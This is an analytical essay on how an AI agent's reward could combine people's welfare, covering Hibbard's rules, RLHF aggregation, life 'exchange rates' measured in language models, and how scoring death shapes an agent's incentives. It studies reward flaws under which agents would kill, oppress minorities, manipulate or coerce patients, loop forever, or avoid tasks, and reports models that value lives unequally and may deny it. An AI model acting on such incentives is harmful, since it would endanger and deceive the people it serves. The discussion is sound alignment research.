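Hibbard also thought the worst-off rule politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies do not help only their least fortunate members. The rule has a further problem when the worst-off person dies. In practice, it also magnifies errors, whereas Hibbard liked averaging partly because it filters out inconsistencies in people's ratings. If the agent mistakenly records a 0 for one person in a million, it will record about 8,000 zeros among 8 billion people, and the lowest rating will very likely be a mistake.

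The lowest rating may also come from someone who is not badly off. A poor woman who has learned to expect little may rate her life at 0.7, while a gloomy millionaire rates his at 0.2. The average rule is less sensitive to temperament. If the millionaire rates every future 0.3 too low, every future's average falls by the same amount and the agent's choice stays the same. Hibbard knew that ratings are subjective, but he distrusted objective measures of well-being because they would depend on rules that might be ambiguous and judges who might be corrupt.

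### What each rule does for minorities

Hibbard said that his formula protects minorities to a degree that depends on f. Suppose everyone in a town has a welfare of 0.8, and the agent could oppress ten people, lowering their welfare to 0.05 and raising everyone else's to 0.9. Under the average rule, oppression increases the agent's reward once the majority has 76 members. If f is the square root, the threshold is 124. A more sharply curved f would raise the threshold further, but for any f that Hibbard's definition allows, oppression would increase the reward if the majority were large enough.

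Under the worst-off rule, the agent refuses no matter how large the majority is. But this rule protects whoever is worst off, not minorities as such. If one person elsewhere stays at 0.04 whatever the agent does, the agent has no reason to spare the ten.

The rules all count people's ratings regardless of the reasons for them. If members of the majority rate a future highly because the minority suffers in it, their satisfaction counts in full. Harsanyi wanted to exclude malicious preferences. Hibbard expected people's self-interest to balance out because everyone has the same weight, but that is less reassuring when ninety people share an interest against ten.

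### How preference training combines people

Developers of language models already combine many people's judgements, often without deliberately choosing a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(someone prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

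The developers pool everyone's comparisons, so one set of scores has to represent people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which support low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 0.05 in welfare when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 0.8. Mentioning the grants raises average welfare by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. But it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants.

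Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, no matter how many it has. Preference training ranks answers correctly if people's disagreements are random noise that is the same for every answer. Otherwise it tends to give too little weight to strong feelings, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of fanatics. People may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

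Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer and judge the answer by a score near the bottom of that range, which is similar in spirit to the worst-off rule. They tested it on data that mixed instructions to prefer helpful answers with instructions to prefer harmless ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The most cautious version of their method did so 13.4% of the time, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only slightly lower.

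*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys other consequences of the Borda count. The method favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them. It is also sensitive to near-copies, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to answer Y. If these are the only two answers, X wins. Now add Y′, a slightly worse paraphrase of Y that everyone ranks just below it. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average score is 0.6. Y beats X 40% of the time and Y′ every time, so its average score is 0.7, and Y wins. Arrow's condition rules out this kind of influence from a third option. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but someone must define "close".

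A real reward model can also fail to respect unanimous preferences, a condition that even the Borda count satisfies. The model has to score all answers with the same limited set of parameters, and the best overall fit may put two answers in the wrong order even though everyone agrees which is better. Halpern and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but do not show that they are common.

### How much welfare the comparisons lose

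In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the worst-case loss. They defined a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility. In their analysis, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. When β is high, people's choices reveal which answer they prefer but little about how strongly.

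If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 for some population. With β = 5, people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, yet even the best method may deliver only about 39% of the achievable average welfare. RLHF's distortion is at least about β. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one, and Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

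In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model would give. If the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. This suggests that disagreement among users does not by itself ruin RLHF. The paper refines the earlier result, and Haghtalab worked on both. Both papers give worst-case bounds, and neither measures how much welfare a deployed model loses.

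Distortion is measured against the average rule. Concave weighting needs more information, because one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to optimise any welfare formula, under certain assumptions. Response times may also reveal how strongly people feel. But putting different people's preferences on a common scale remains a problem. A model that assumes everyone's choices are equally noisy treats people who answer consistently as caring more, so hesitant people lose influence.

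Another proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, does not use scores. Its goal is a way of answering that no alternative beats in more than half of comparisons on average. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cal, this means choosing X, Y or Z with probability one third each. The method achieves the minimum distortion of about β/2. Choosing at random is reasonable for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, since each group gets the answer it prefers some of the time. But if an agent made one irreversible choice for everyone this way, two of the three people, selected by chance, would be left with a future they like less than another on offer.

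Developers can also train separate reward models for different groups, or adapt one model to each user. This avoids some of the conflict when people want different answers to their own questions. It helps much less with Hibbard's agent, because its choices affect a world everyone shares.

### How language models trade off lives

Language models may also weigh people against one another in ways that nobody intended. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 23 models chose between pairs of outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility, with some random variation, to each outcome so that differences in utility matched how often a model preferred one outcome to another. Larger models were more consistent, and for the largest, the probability of a circular preference among three outcomes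 was below 1%.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. The logarithm makes these figures sensitive to small changes in b. If two countries have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of ten to one, and a difference of 0.5 gives less than three to one. The curve also implies that each extra life matters less when the model is already saving many. Concave weighting doesn't have this effect, because it reduces the value of further gains to the same person, not of further people.

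A critic reran part of the experiment with the published code and got a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When the question also stated that the people in the other option would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The critic argued that the models had been choosing which news they would rather hear rather than whom to save. The lead author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world in this way. He agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

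The ranking of groups seems more robust than the size of the ratios. Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, applied a similar method to newer models in late 2025 and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued people roughly equally across race and sex. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it measures which people, companies and countries they favour, so it does not show whether they still value lives unequally.

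Other research gives reason to doubt that such answers reveal stable values. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found that coherent preferences were rare when models faced trade-offs designed for AI systems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that survey questions have significant limitations as a way to measure models' cultural values. An A-or-B answer also shows little about what a model would do if lives depended on its choice.

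Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, a representative group that deliberates on public questions. They simulated the citizens with language models, using profiles from US census data, and trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices. Its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can change the trade-offs in a model's answers, but the new trade-offs came from a model's predictions of what citizens would choose.

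### Maximising people's power instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that makes no attempt to learn what people want. It tries to increase their power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. For each person h, it calculates

X_h = sum over possible goals g of (probability that h achieves g when pursuing it)^ζ

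and defines her power as W_h = log₂ X_h, measured in bits. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or no power. The agent therefore has a reason to make people's options reliable as well as numerous.

It adds up −2^(−W_h) across people, which is a form of concave weighting, and then adjusts for how power is spread over time. Taking away someone's last choice between two options reduces their term from −0.5 to −1. Anyone else who already has two options can gain less than 0.5, even from unlimited power, so the agent will never take away one person's last choice to benefit one such person. It might do so to benefit several people. If three others go from two options to four, each gains 0.25, and their total gain of 0.75 exceeds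 the first person's loss of 0.5.

The common scale here is the probability of achieving a goal, which avoids comparing how intensely people feel. But someone has to decide which possible goals to include and how finely to divide them. For example, if the list had fifty kinds of music and one kind of prayer, a music lover would score higher on power than a monk.

The agent doesn't measure whether people achieve their actual goals, so it gains nothing by giving them goals that are easier to satisfy. It does have a reason to make people more rational, because they would then pursue any goal more effectively, though some might not welcome that. Heitzig and Potham regard power as essential for well-being and cautiously suggest that maximising it may be safer than maximising utility directly. A person in constant bliss with no choices would score badly, so the proposal avoids the outcome in Powell's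 example of the pleasure centres. But a grieving widow with money and good health would score well, and the agent would have no reason to comfort her unless her grief stopped her from pursuing her goals.

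## How the reward treats a person's death

All of these formulas need a number for every member of the counted population, and a dead person no longer supplies one. Suppose for now that nobody is born, so that the counted population changes only when someone dies. The number the designer assigns to the dead then determines whether the agent has a reason to kill people or keep them alive.

### Three ways to count a dead person

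Suppose nine people have a welfare of 0.8 and a tenth has 0.2, so the mean is 0.74. When someone dies, the agent could remove that person from the average, keep counting them at their last value, or count them at zero:

| Rule for the dead | Mean if the unhappy person dies | Mean if a happy person dies |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | **0.80** | 0.73 |
| Keep their last value | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Count them at zero | 0.72 | 0.66 |

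An agent that leaves the dead out of its average gains 0.06 when the unhappy person dies. Leaving someone out of an average has the same effect as counting them at the survivors' average, so this agent treats death as equal to a life with welfare 0.8. If people's welfare varies, it can keep killing whoever is below the new mean until only the happiest are left.

Economists have found the same fault in measures of poverty. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003) pointed out in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* that all the common measures show less poverty when a poor person dies. They proposed that people who die early should still be counted until the date they would have reached a normal age, such as 80. Suppose a village always has one poor and one rich inhabitant, and someone with the same income replaces each of them at death. If the poor live to 40 and the rich to 80, the usual poverty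 rate is one half. Under the new rule it is two thirds, because the count also includes the previous poor inhabitant, who would not yet be 80. A speaker at a Tinbergen Institute seminar argued that measures that ignore mortality implicitly assume that death is preferable to poverty. His alternative assumes only that someone who died prematurely is no better off than a poor person.

Hibbard's agent could not safely use the same age limit. If it counted the living at any age but the dead only up to age 80, the death of an unhappy woman of 85 would immediately remove her from the average and increase the agent's reward.

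Keeping a person's last welfare value after death rewards killing people at their happiest, although it seems neutral in the table. Suppose a woman's welfare is 0.9 this year and will be 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in the next four. She contributes 3.5 over the five years if she lives, but 4.5 if the agent kills her at the end of the first, because her value stays at 0.9. The agent could get an even higher reward by raising her welfare to its maximum for a day and killing her before it falls.

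Kanbur and Mukherjee thought that a measure should in principle assign the dead the income they would have had if they had lived. An agent that treated welfare this way would gain nothing by killing the woman early, because her decline would still count. But it would also have no reason to save her from drowning, because she would count the same whether or not it rescued her.

### Why Hibbard chose the lowest value

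The zero-at-death rule counts the dead at the lowest possible value, which gives the agent a reason to rescue people and to avoid killing them. Hibbard wanted the rule to protect unhappy people, and in 2005 he was thinking of people made inconsolable by physical or mental illness.

By 2014, Hibbard also wanted the agent's design to be consistent with its goal. He considered an agent that removes people from the counted population, D, only after they have died and before it calculates its next action. Such an agent would not gain by killing anyone, because its calculations would still include everyone currently alive. But the removal would be a fixed step in its program that did not follow from maximising its utility. He preferred to keep the dead in D with a value of zero, which avoids this inconsistency.

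The mismatch would seldom affect what the agent does. If the agent already counts future deaths as zero, dropping people once they are dead changes only the number it divides by. For example, it prefers a future in which nine survivors have a welfare of 0.85 to one in which they have 0.8, whether it divides by nine or ten. Without births, the two designs differ only on whether to revive the dead.

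Under the zero-at-death rule, every killing loses the agent some reward, but it loses less if the victim is unhappy. If the agent maximises average welfare, it gains overall by killing a person at 0.2 if his death lets it raise five others from 0.8 to 0.85, perhaps by sharing out his property. To gain by killing someone at 0.8, it would have to raise 17 others by the same amount. If the agent averages square roots instead, it would have to raise 17 others in the first case and 33 in the second. Concave weighting protects both people better and narrows the relative gap between them, but the unhappy person is still less protected.

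### The worst-off rule after a death

Hibbard's worst-off rule stops working once anyone in the counted population has died, because the lowest value is then zero and nothing the agent does for the living can raise it. A future in which the nine survivors are at 0.9 scores the same as one in which they are at 0.1, or one in which the agent has killed them all. About two people die every second worldwide, so an agent that served everyone would almost immediately have no reason to prefer one action to another.

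Hibbard proposed both rules in 2005 and worried about inconsolable people, but he did not mention that the zero-at-death rule treats every dead person as inconsolable.

Hibbard described this difficulty in 2014, and none of the other values he considered assigning to a dead person removes it. If the person at 0.2 dies and keeps that value, the lowest value cannot rise above 0.2, so the agent has no reason to help survivors who are already above it. Leaving him out of the calculation raises the lowest value from 0.2 to 0.8, which rewards killing him. So does giving him any value higher than his last one. Hibbard gave this as one reason for preferring concave weighting. When the agent averages square roots, the unhappy person's death lowers the result from 0.850 to 0.805, and the agent can still raise it by helping the survivors.

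Leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, would also give the agent a reason to act after a death. But it would put preventing deaths above everything else. The agent would let nine people's welfare fall from 0.8 to 0.01 in order to keep the tenth alive at 0.01.

### Whose death sets the rating to zero

Hibbard's formula of 2014 does not quite match this account. The agent asks its model of each person d to rate possible futures, and the rating is

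u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′))

Here z′ is the future that d rates, and z_x is the history from which the agent takes d's values. Hibbard set the rating to 0 if d is dead at the end of z_x. He did not mention whether d is dead at the end of z′.

If the agent takes d's values from the future it is evaluating, z_x and z′ are the same, and the rule works as Hibbard described it in 2005, with d giving a 0 to any future in which d is dead. But Hibbard had rejected future values because they reward the agent for altering people, and his final formula takes values from the present. Everyone who could still be killed is alive in the present, so the rule does not apply to them. A living person can instead give a future that contains her own death any rating from 0 to 1.

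Two hypothetical patients show the difference. One is a woman with a painful terminal illness who would rather die soon than have more treatment. The other is a man with severe depression that treatment would cure, but he cannot now imagine enjoying life again.

| Patient | Values taken from | Treatment | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminally ill woman | the future | **0.1** | 0 |
| Terminally ill woman | the present | 0.1 | **0.4** |
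| Depressed man | the future | **0.7** | 0 |
| Depressed man | the present | 0.2 | **0.3** |

With future values, the agent treats both patients, although the woman does not want treatment. With present values, it lets the woman die as she wishes, but it also has a reason to let the man die or even to kill him. Hibbard introduced the rule to prevent this outcome. Most people would rate their own deaths very low, which would protect them but not someone who has lost the wish to live.

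Hibbard probably meant the rule to cover deaths the agent might cause, since he discussed what would happen if its model predicted someone's death. A designer could specify that any future in which d is dead gets a 0 from d, whatever d thinks of it. The agent would then treat both patients. It would also ignore a father's willingness to die to save his child, except to the extent that the child's own rating counts.

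Present values have another consequence after a death. When the agent next updates its model, the dead person is dead at z_x and gives 0 to every future, including futures in which the agent has brought her back to life. The agent therefore gains nothing on her account by reviving her. It also stops considering what she wanted to happen after her death, even if it gave weight to this while she was alive. So keeping the dead at zero does not bring the consistency that Hibbard wanted, because her death still changes the agent's goal. (Whether the dead have interests that an agent should serve is a separate question.)

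In Hibbard's self-modelling design, a death can also hide manipulation. This agent filters out past actions that made people's ratings of the same events more favourable. Suppose it gives 100 people a drug that kills one of them and makes the other 99 rate the following years at 0.805 instead of 0.8. The person who died would have rated those years at 0.5 before taking the drug. The survivors' ratings rise by 0.495 in total, but the dead person's rating falls from 0.5 to 0. The overall total falls by 0.005, so the filter doesn't remove the action.

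### Euthanasia and forced survival

If the agent counts every future death at zero, it never rates death as better than suffering, however severe. The philosopher David Hume argued, in an essay published posthumously in 1777, that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation. Hibbard's scale cannot rate a life as worse than death. A patient in agony rates her condition at 0 or slightly above, so the agent gains little or nothing by keeping her alive and never gains by letting her die.

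The agent will not necessarily prolong a life regardless of the harm to others. Under the average rule, keeping one patient alive for a year at a welfare of 0.01 is worth no more than raising one other person's welfare by 0.01 for a year, so the agent will not deprive everyone else in a hospital to do it. But it ignores the harm to the patient herself. If she refuses an operation, the agent will force it on her, because a year at 0.05 after surgery scores higher than 0 for death.

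Hibbard told Powell that what people say is part of how they express their emotions. If so, the patient's refusal could lower the happiness the agent attributes to her, but not below zero, so no protest by her can make the agent prefer her death.

With future values, the agent would also have a reason to revive the dead. Suppose ten people are dead and eight are alive at 0.8. Reviving the ten to lives at 0.1 adds 1.0 to the total, while raising the eight living people to 0.9 adds 0.8. The agent would choose the revivals, even if the dead had asked not to come back. Many people would welcome a machine that tried to revive the dead, but perhaps not one that would rather revive ten people to miserable lives than help the living.

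The reward could instead give death a higher value, so that some lives fall below it. *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox* (Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2012) does something similar for poverty statistics. It assigns people who died prematurely a "welfare-neutral" income, at which living on and dying are equally good. In Belgian data, counting the dead at the incomes they had when alive raised poverty rates by about one percentage point. Counting them at the welfare-neutral income raised the rates by six or seven points, so the income assigned to the dead affected the rates much more than the decision to include them.

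Scoring death requires more caution in an agent's reward than in a statistic, because the agent can act on the score. Suppose its designers score death at 0.3. In the example of the ten people, killing the person at 0.2 would then raise the mean from 0.74 to 0.75, and the agent would gain the same reward whether he asked to live or to die.

This difficulty affects any fixed value for death. If the value is c and a person would otherwise live with welfare r, the death changes that person's contribution to the reward by c − r. If c is high enough for the agent to favour the death of someone who wants to die, the agent also favours killing anyone with the same welfare who wants to live. To distinguish the two cases, the agent needs to know what each person wants, which it cannot determine from welfare alone.

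A person's present ratings reflect whether she wishes to die, but they do not separate a settled wish from a symptom of treatable illness. Laws that permit assisted dying usually require the patient to repeat the request and doctors to confirm that she is able to decide. An agent could similarly use ratings the person gave on several dates. Its designers would have to decide how long a wish must last and which states of mind disqualify it.

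Hibbard thought that euthanasia was a matter for political debate. But an agent with the zero-at-death rule would expect a higher reward if the law forbade euthanasia, so it would have a reason to influence the vote.

### How reinforcement learning treats endings

Programmers of RL agents have a closely related problem when an episode ends, for example because a robot falls over or a game is lost. The agent receives no more reward, so its return is the same as if every later reward were zero. Ending the episode therefore lowers the return if the rewards the agent would otherwise have received are positive, and raises it if they are negative.

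Suppose a care robot loses a point for every hour its patient is in pain, and its episode ends when she dies. The robot can then improve its return by letting her die. If it instead gained a point for every hour without pain, it would have a reason to keep her alive. Hibbard's rule of scoring the dead as zero avoids rewarding death only if "zero" means the bottom of the scale. On a scale from −1 to 0, a dead person has to count as −1.

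Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied an ideal agent that knows its environment, and defined its death as the point at which it stops receiving observations. For this agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of zero for ever. The agent avoids certain death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks death if they are all negative. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but not here, because the reward for being dead stays at zero. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

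The effect also occurs in practical systems. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from imitation learning, in which an agent learns a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The agent learns a reward of 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second and about 0 for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert has a return of 0.77, going back once before finishing has a return of 1.06, and going back and forth for ever has a return of about 15. Because the learned rewards for behaving like the expert are positive, the agent gets the highest return by never finishing the task.

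*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this "survival bias". It calls the opposite fault, in which an agent with negative rewards ends the episode as soon as it can, "termination bias". These biases can make a bad algorithm look good. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes a pair of tasks that are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

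*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes a solution very similar to Hibbard's. It argues that a value of zero after an episode ends is not neutral, and proposes deliberately setting the value too low, whatever the other rewards are. This should stop an agent from repeating failures just because they end a run of penalties. The method suits tasks in which ending early is a failure, and Hibbard's rule likewise assumes that every death is a failure.

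Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to learn the value of the ending from the expert's demonstrations. A critic might object that a single learned value does not distinguish endings that complete the task from those that do not. The zero-at-death rule has the same limitation, since it gives the same value to a murder, an accident and a peaceful death at 95.

In most of these examples, the environment determines which events end an episode. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a language model in training, by contrast, ends its own answers. Longer answers can improve accuracy on hard problems, but they may also become verbose and accumulate errors. Some developers therefore add a penalty that grows as an answer runs further past a set length. This gives them control over when answers end, whether the main reward is positive or negative. A designer of Hibbard's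 agent could likewise add a separate term for deaths.

### A separate penalty for causing death

The designer could give the dead a moderate value, such as 0.3, and subtract a penalty for each death the agent causes. Some lives could then score lower than death without the agent gaining reward by ending them.

The size of the penalty is hard to choose because one large enough to stop the agent from killing a person to benefit others can also stop it from taking small medical risks. Let one unit of welfare be one person at a rating of 1 for one year. If killing someone would give a million people an extra 0.01 each for a year, they gain 10,000 units, so the penalty must be larger than that to prevent the killing. But if an operation would raise a patient from 0.4 to 0.7 for 30 years, a gain of 9 units, and has a 1% risk of killing her, a penalty of 10,000 makes the expected penalty 100 units,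 so the agent refuses to operate. It would refuse even if the risk were one in a thousand, because the expected penalty would be 10 units.

A large penalty may also lead the agent to avoid situations in which anyone could die. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a similar failure in agents that learn from a supervisor's emergency stop. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. They addressed this by combining the stops with an earlier, imperfect policy that contained some information about the task. People's ratings would give Hibbard's agent this kind of information, but a penalty of 10,000 could easily outweigh them, and the agent might confine everyone to safe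 rooms.

The designer could make the penalty depend on the agent's responsibility for a death. Yun and Oren (2022) argue in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction* that a robot's utility should reflect blame and accountability as well as outcomes, and that designers cannot do this by valuing each state separately. An agent that operated on a patient with her informed consent might then bear little blame if she died, but it would bear full blame if it killed her to benefit others.

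The designers must decide whether to penalise the agent for deaths it allows. If they don't, and the reward sets a dead person's welfare at 0.3, the agent gains by letting a man choke to death when his welfare is below 0.3. If they penalise it for every death it could have prevented, it has a reason to force treatment on patients who refuse. Exempting the deaths of people who refuse treatment would avoid both results, but the agent could then gain by persuading unhappy people to refuse.

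Keeping the dead at zero removes the motive for that kind of persuasion. A designer could combine this with a firm rule against treating competent adults without their consent. The agent would then try to persuade a dying patient to accept another operation, perhaps by pestering or frightening her, but it could not operate if she still refused. It would never help her to die, so where the law allowed assisted dying, she would need a human doctor, and the agent would have a reason to keep that doctor away.

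## Whether the dead have interests, and how an agent could serve them

Under the zero-at-death rule, a dead person's score is the same in every future. If a woman dies and leaves an unpublished novel, the agent has no reason on her account to print it rather than burn it. Whether that is a defect depends on what "the welfare of the dead" means. The phrase covers three separate questions:

- Is death bad for the person who dies?
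- Can events after someone's death make things go better or worse for that person?
- Does the welfare a person had in life still count after death?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls the claim that death can harm the person who dies the "harm thesis", and the claim that events after her death can harm her the "posthumous harm thesis". The book chapter *Posthumous harms* notes with some surprise that many philosophers think the two theses are either both true or both false. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, points out that a hedonist can accept the first and reject the second. She can believe that death is bad for someone because it deprives him of years of pleasure, and that later events can't matter to him because he will never feel them.

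The question about past welfare has the easiest answer, at least while the number of people stays the same. A dead woman's happiness in life is now fixed. An agent that adds it to its total adds the same amount to every future it compares, so its choices don't change. (They may change when the agent can affect how many people exist.)

### Epicurus and the deprivation account

The classic argument that death is not bad for the person who dies comes from Epicurus's *Letter to Menoeceus*. He held that good and evil require awareness, and that death removes all awareness. He added that a person and their death never exist at the same time. He wanted to free people from fear, but an agent that accepted his argument would count a painless killing as no loss to the victim.

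Feinberg (1977), in *Harm and Self-Interest*, described a killing in which the death itself is the only thing that might be bad. An unseen assailant shoots a man in the back of the head. The man has many projects but no dependants and no friends close enough to mourn him, and he dies before he knows he is in danger. Nobody suffers, yet most people would say that something terrible has happened to him. Feinberg's explanation was that the man had an interest in staying alive, because he needed to be alive to achieve or enjoy almost everything else he wanted.

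As the philosopher Simon Cushing points out, anyone who rejects the Epicurean conclusion has to specify who is harmed, what the harm is and when it happens. In *Death*, Nagel (1970) answered that the victim is the person who was alive, and that the harm is the loss of the life he would otherwise have had. He thought this misfortune need not have a date. Although Bach had more life than Schubert, Shakespeare has not suffered more death than Proust by being dead longer, because being dead is not a bad condition that gets worse with time.

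Hibbard's rule treats death much as the deprivation account does. When the agent compares a future in which someone lives with one in which she dies, her contribution to the total differs by the welfare she would have had. If she would have lived another 40 years at 0.7 a year, her death removes 28 units before discounting. The death of a woman of 85 with three years left at the same level removes 2.1. This difference fits the common view, which Nagel reports, that the early death of Keats was tragic and the death of Tolstoy at 82 was not. Nagel suspected that Tolstoy's death might also be a tragedy, though a more ordinary one.

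Hibbard and Nagel disagree about lives that are worse than death, for which Hibbard's scale has no numbers. Their views partly overlap, since Nagel thought that experience has value in itself. A life can therefore be worth living, on his view, even when its bad elements outweigh its good ones. But he allowed that enough suffering could perhaps outweigh the value of experience.

### Harm that nobody feels

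The deprivation account does not imply that the dead woman has a stake in her novel. Philosophers who argue that she does usually begin with living people who never learn of their misfortunes. They reject the experience requirement, the principle that an event can be good or bad for someone only if it affects her experience.

Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him and whose polite acquaintances despise him, without his ever noticing. On the experience requirement, none of this is bad for him. Nagel thought this gets the explanation backwards, since discovering a betrayal upsets people because it is bad to be betrayed. Feinberg made a related point with a distinction he took from W. D. Ross. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, and satisfied when the person feels content because she believes it has. Drugs or lies can produce satisfaction without fulfilment. Feinberg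 thought most people care more about fulfilment.

He then extended the argument past death. Suppose that someone spreads lies about him among hundreds of strangers in a distant region, and he never finds out. He has still lost the good name he wanted. If not knowing about the lies doesn't prevent the harm while he is alive, he argued, it shouldn't prevent it after his death, when an enemy forges documents to convince his widow and colleagues that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist.

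Suppose a man spends thirty years building an institution. It might collapse shortly before his death, with his friends hiding this from him, or shortly afterwards. He dies equally content in both cases, and it would be odd if a few weeks determined whether the collapse was a misfortune for him.

Some philosophers accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. According to Heathwood, Ernest Partridge argues from the impossibility of posthumous harm to the experience requirement. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, likewise holds that a wife's secret affair does not harm her husband if he never learns of it, although she wrongs him. This position is consistent, but it implies that a lifetime of undetected betrayal leaves the victim no worse off. Hibbard would have found this uncomfortable, since he did not want his agent to be content with a recording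 of happy dogs.

### Who is harmed, and when

Another objection is that the dead man, unlike the betrayed husband, does not exist. Luper (2012) sets out the resulting argument in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, though he rejects it. If an event after a man's death harms him, he must incur the harm at some time. It seems he cannot incur it while alive, because the event would then cause something earlier than itself, or at any other time, because he would not exist.

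In 1977 Feinberg argued that the direct victims of harm are interests, and that some interests outlast their owners. Interests that need the person's own participation, such as the wish to enjoy a new house, end when the person dies. His interests in his reputation, his causes and his children's prosperity remain, and we can attribute harm to him when they are damaged, just as we charge his debts to his estate. Heathwood reports that Feinberg later abandoned this theory because it treated each interest as a little person.

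Feinberg's later view follows George Pitcher, who argued in 1984 that the victim is the person as he was before death. In one of Pitcher's examples, recounted by Hauskeller, the philosopher George Berkeley has a son who will inevitably die young. Berkeley does not want this, so having such a son is already a misfortune for him, whether or not he knows, and it would still have been one if Berkeley had died first. The son's death makes it true that Berkeley was, all along, the father of a boy who would die young, but it does not cause anything in the past.

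Hauskeller objects that this requires the future to be settled in advance. If it is still open during an author's lifetime whether someone will destroy her masterpiece after she dies, it can't already be true then that someone will. Heathwood replies with the case of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette and then smokes another one five years later. The later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, and nobody finds this mysterious. Even if claims about an open future are neither true nor false when people make them, a desire can count as frustrated once the later event occurs. This seems to involve no backward causation, whether the future is open or settled.

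Another objection is that on Pitcher's view no life is ever complete. Hauskeller imagines a great book that someone destroys after its author's death. Two hundred years later a copy turns up and makes the author famous, but eventually the world forgets him again. His life would have to count as bad, then good, then bad again. This is certainly strange, but perhaps only because it is strange to stake one's life on what people in the distant future will think.

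Other philosophers date the harm after death, even though nobody is there to suffer it, or give it no date at all. But a reward has to arrive at some time step. Suppose a woman dies in 2035 and someone breaks a promise to her in 2040. If the harm is dated to 2035, an agent adding up rewards from 2040 onwards will leave it out. The designer would have to record the harm in 2040, when the agent can still prevent it, whatever its correct philosophical date.

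Heathwood considers an argument that past harms should not influence us. In a case from Derek Parfit, a patient who remembers nothing about his surgery would rather learn that he had ten painful hours of it yesterday than that he will have one painful hour tomorrow. If we may discount past harms, posthumous harm could be real and still give nobody a reason to act. But this attitude is less obviously rational towards frustrated desires than towards pain, and it is also less obvious that other people should share it.

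### A broken deathbed promise

Suppose a dying woman asks her brother to burn her diaries. He promises, and she dies comforted. A year later he secretly sells them to a collector, and no living person is any the worse for it. The theories of welfare disagree about whether she is:

| Theory of welfare | Is she worse off? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | She feels nothing after her death |
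| Desire satisfaction, without restrictions | Yes | She wanted him to burn the diaries and he did not |
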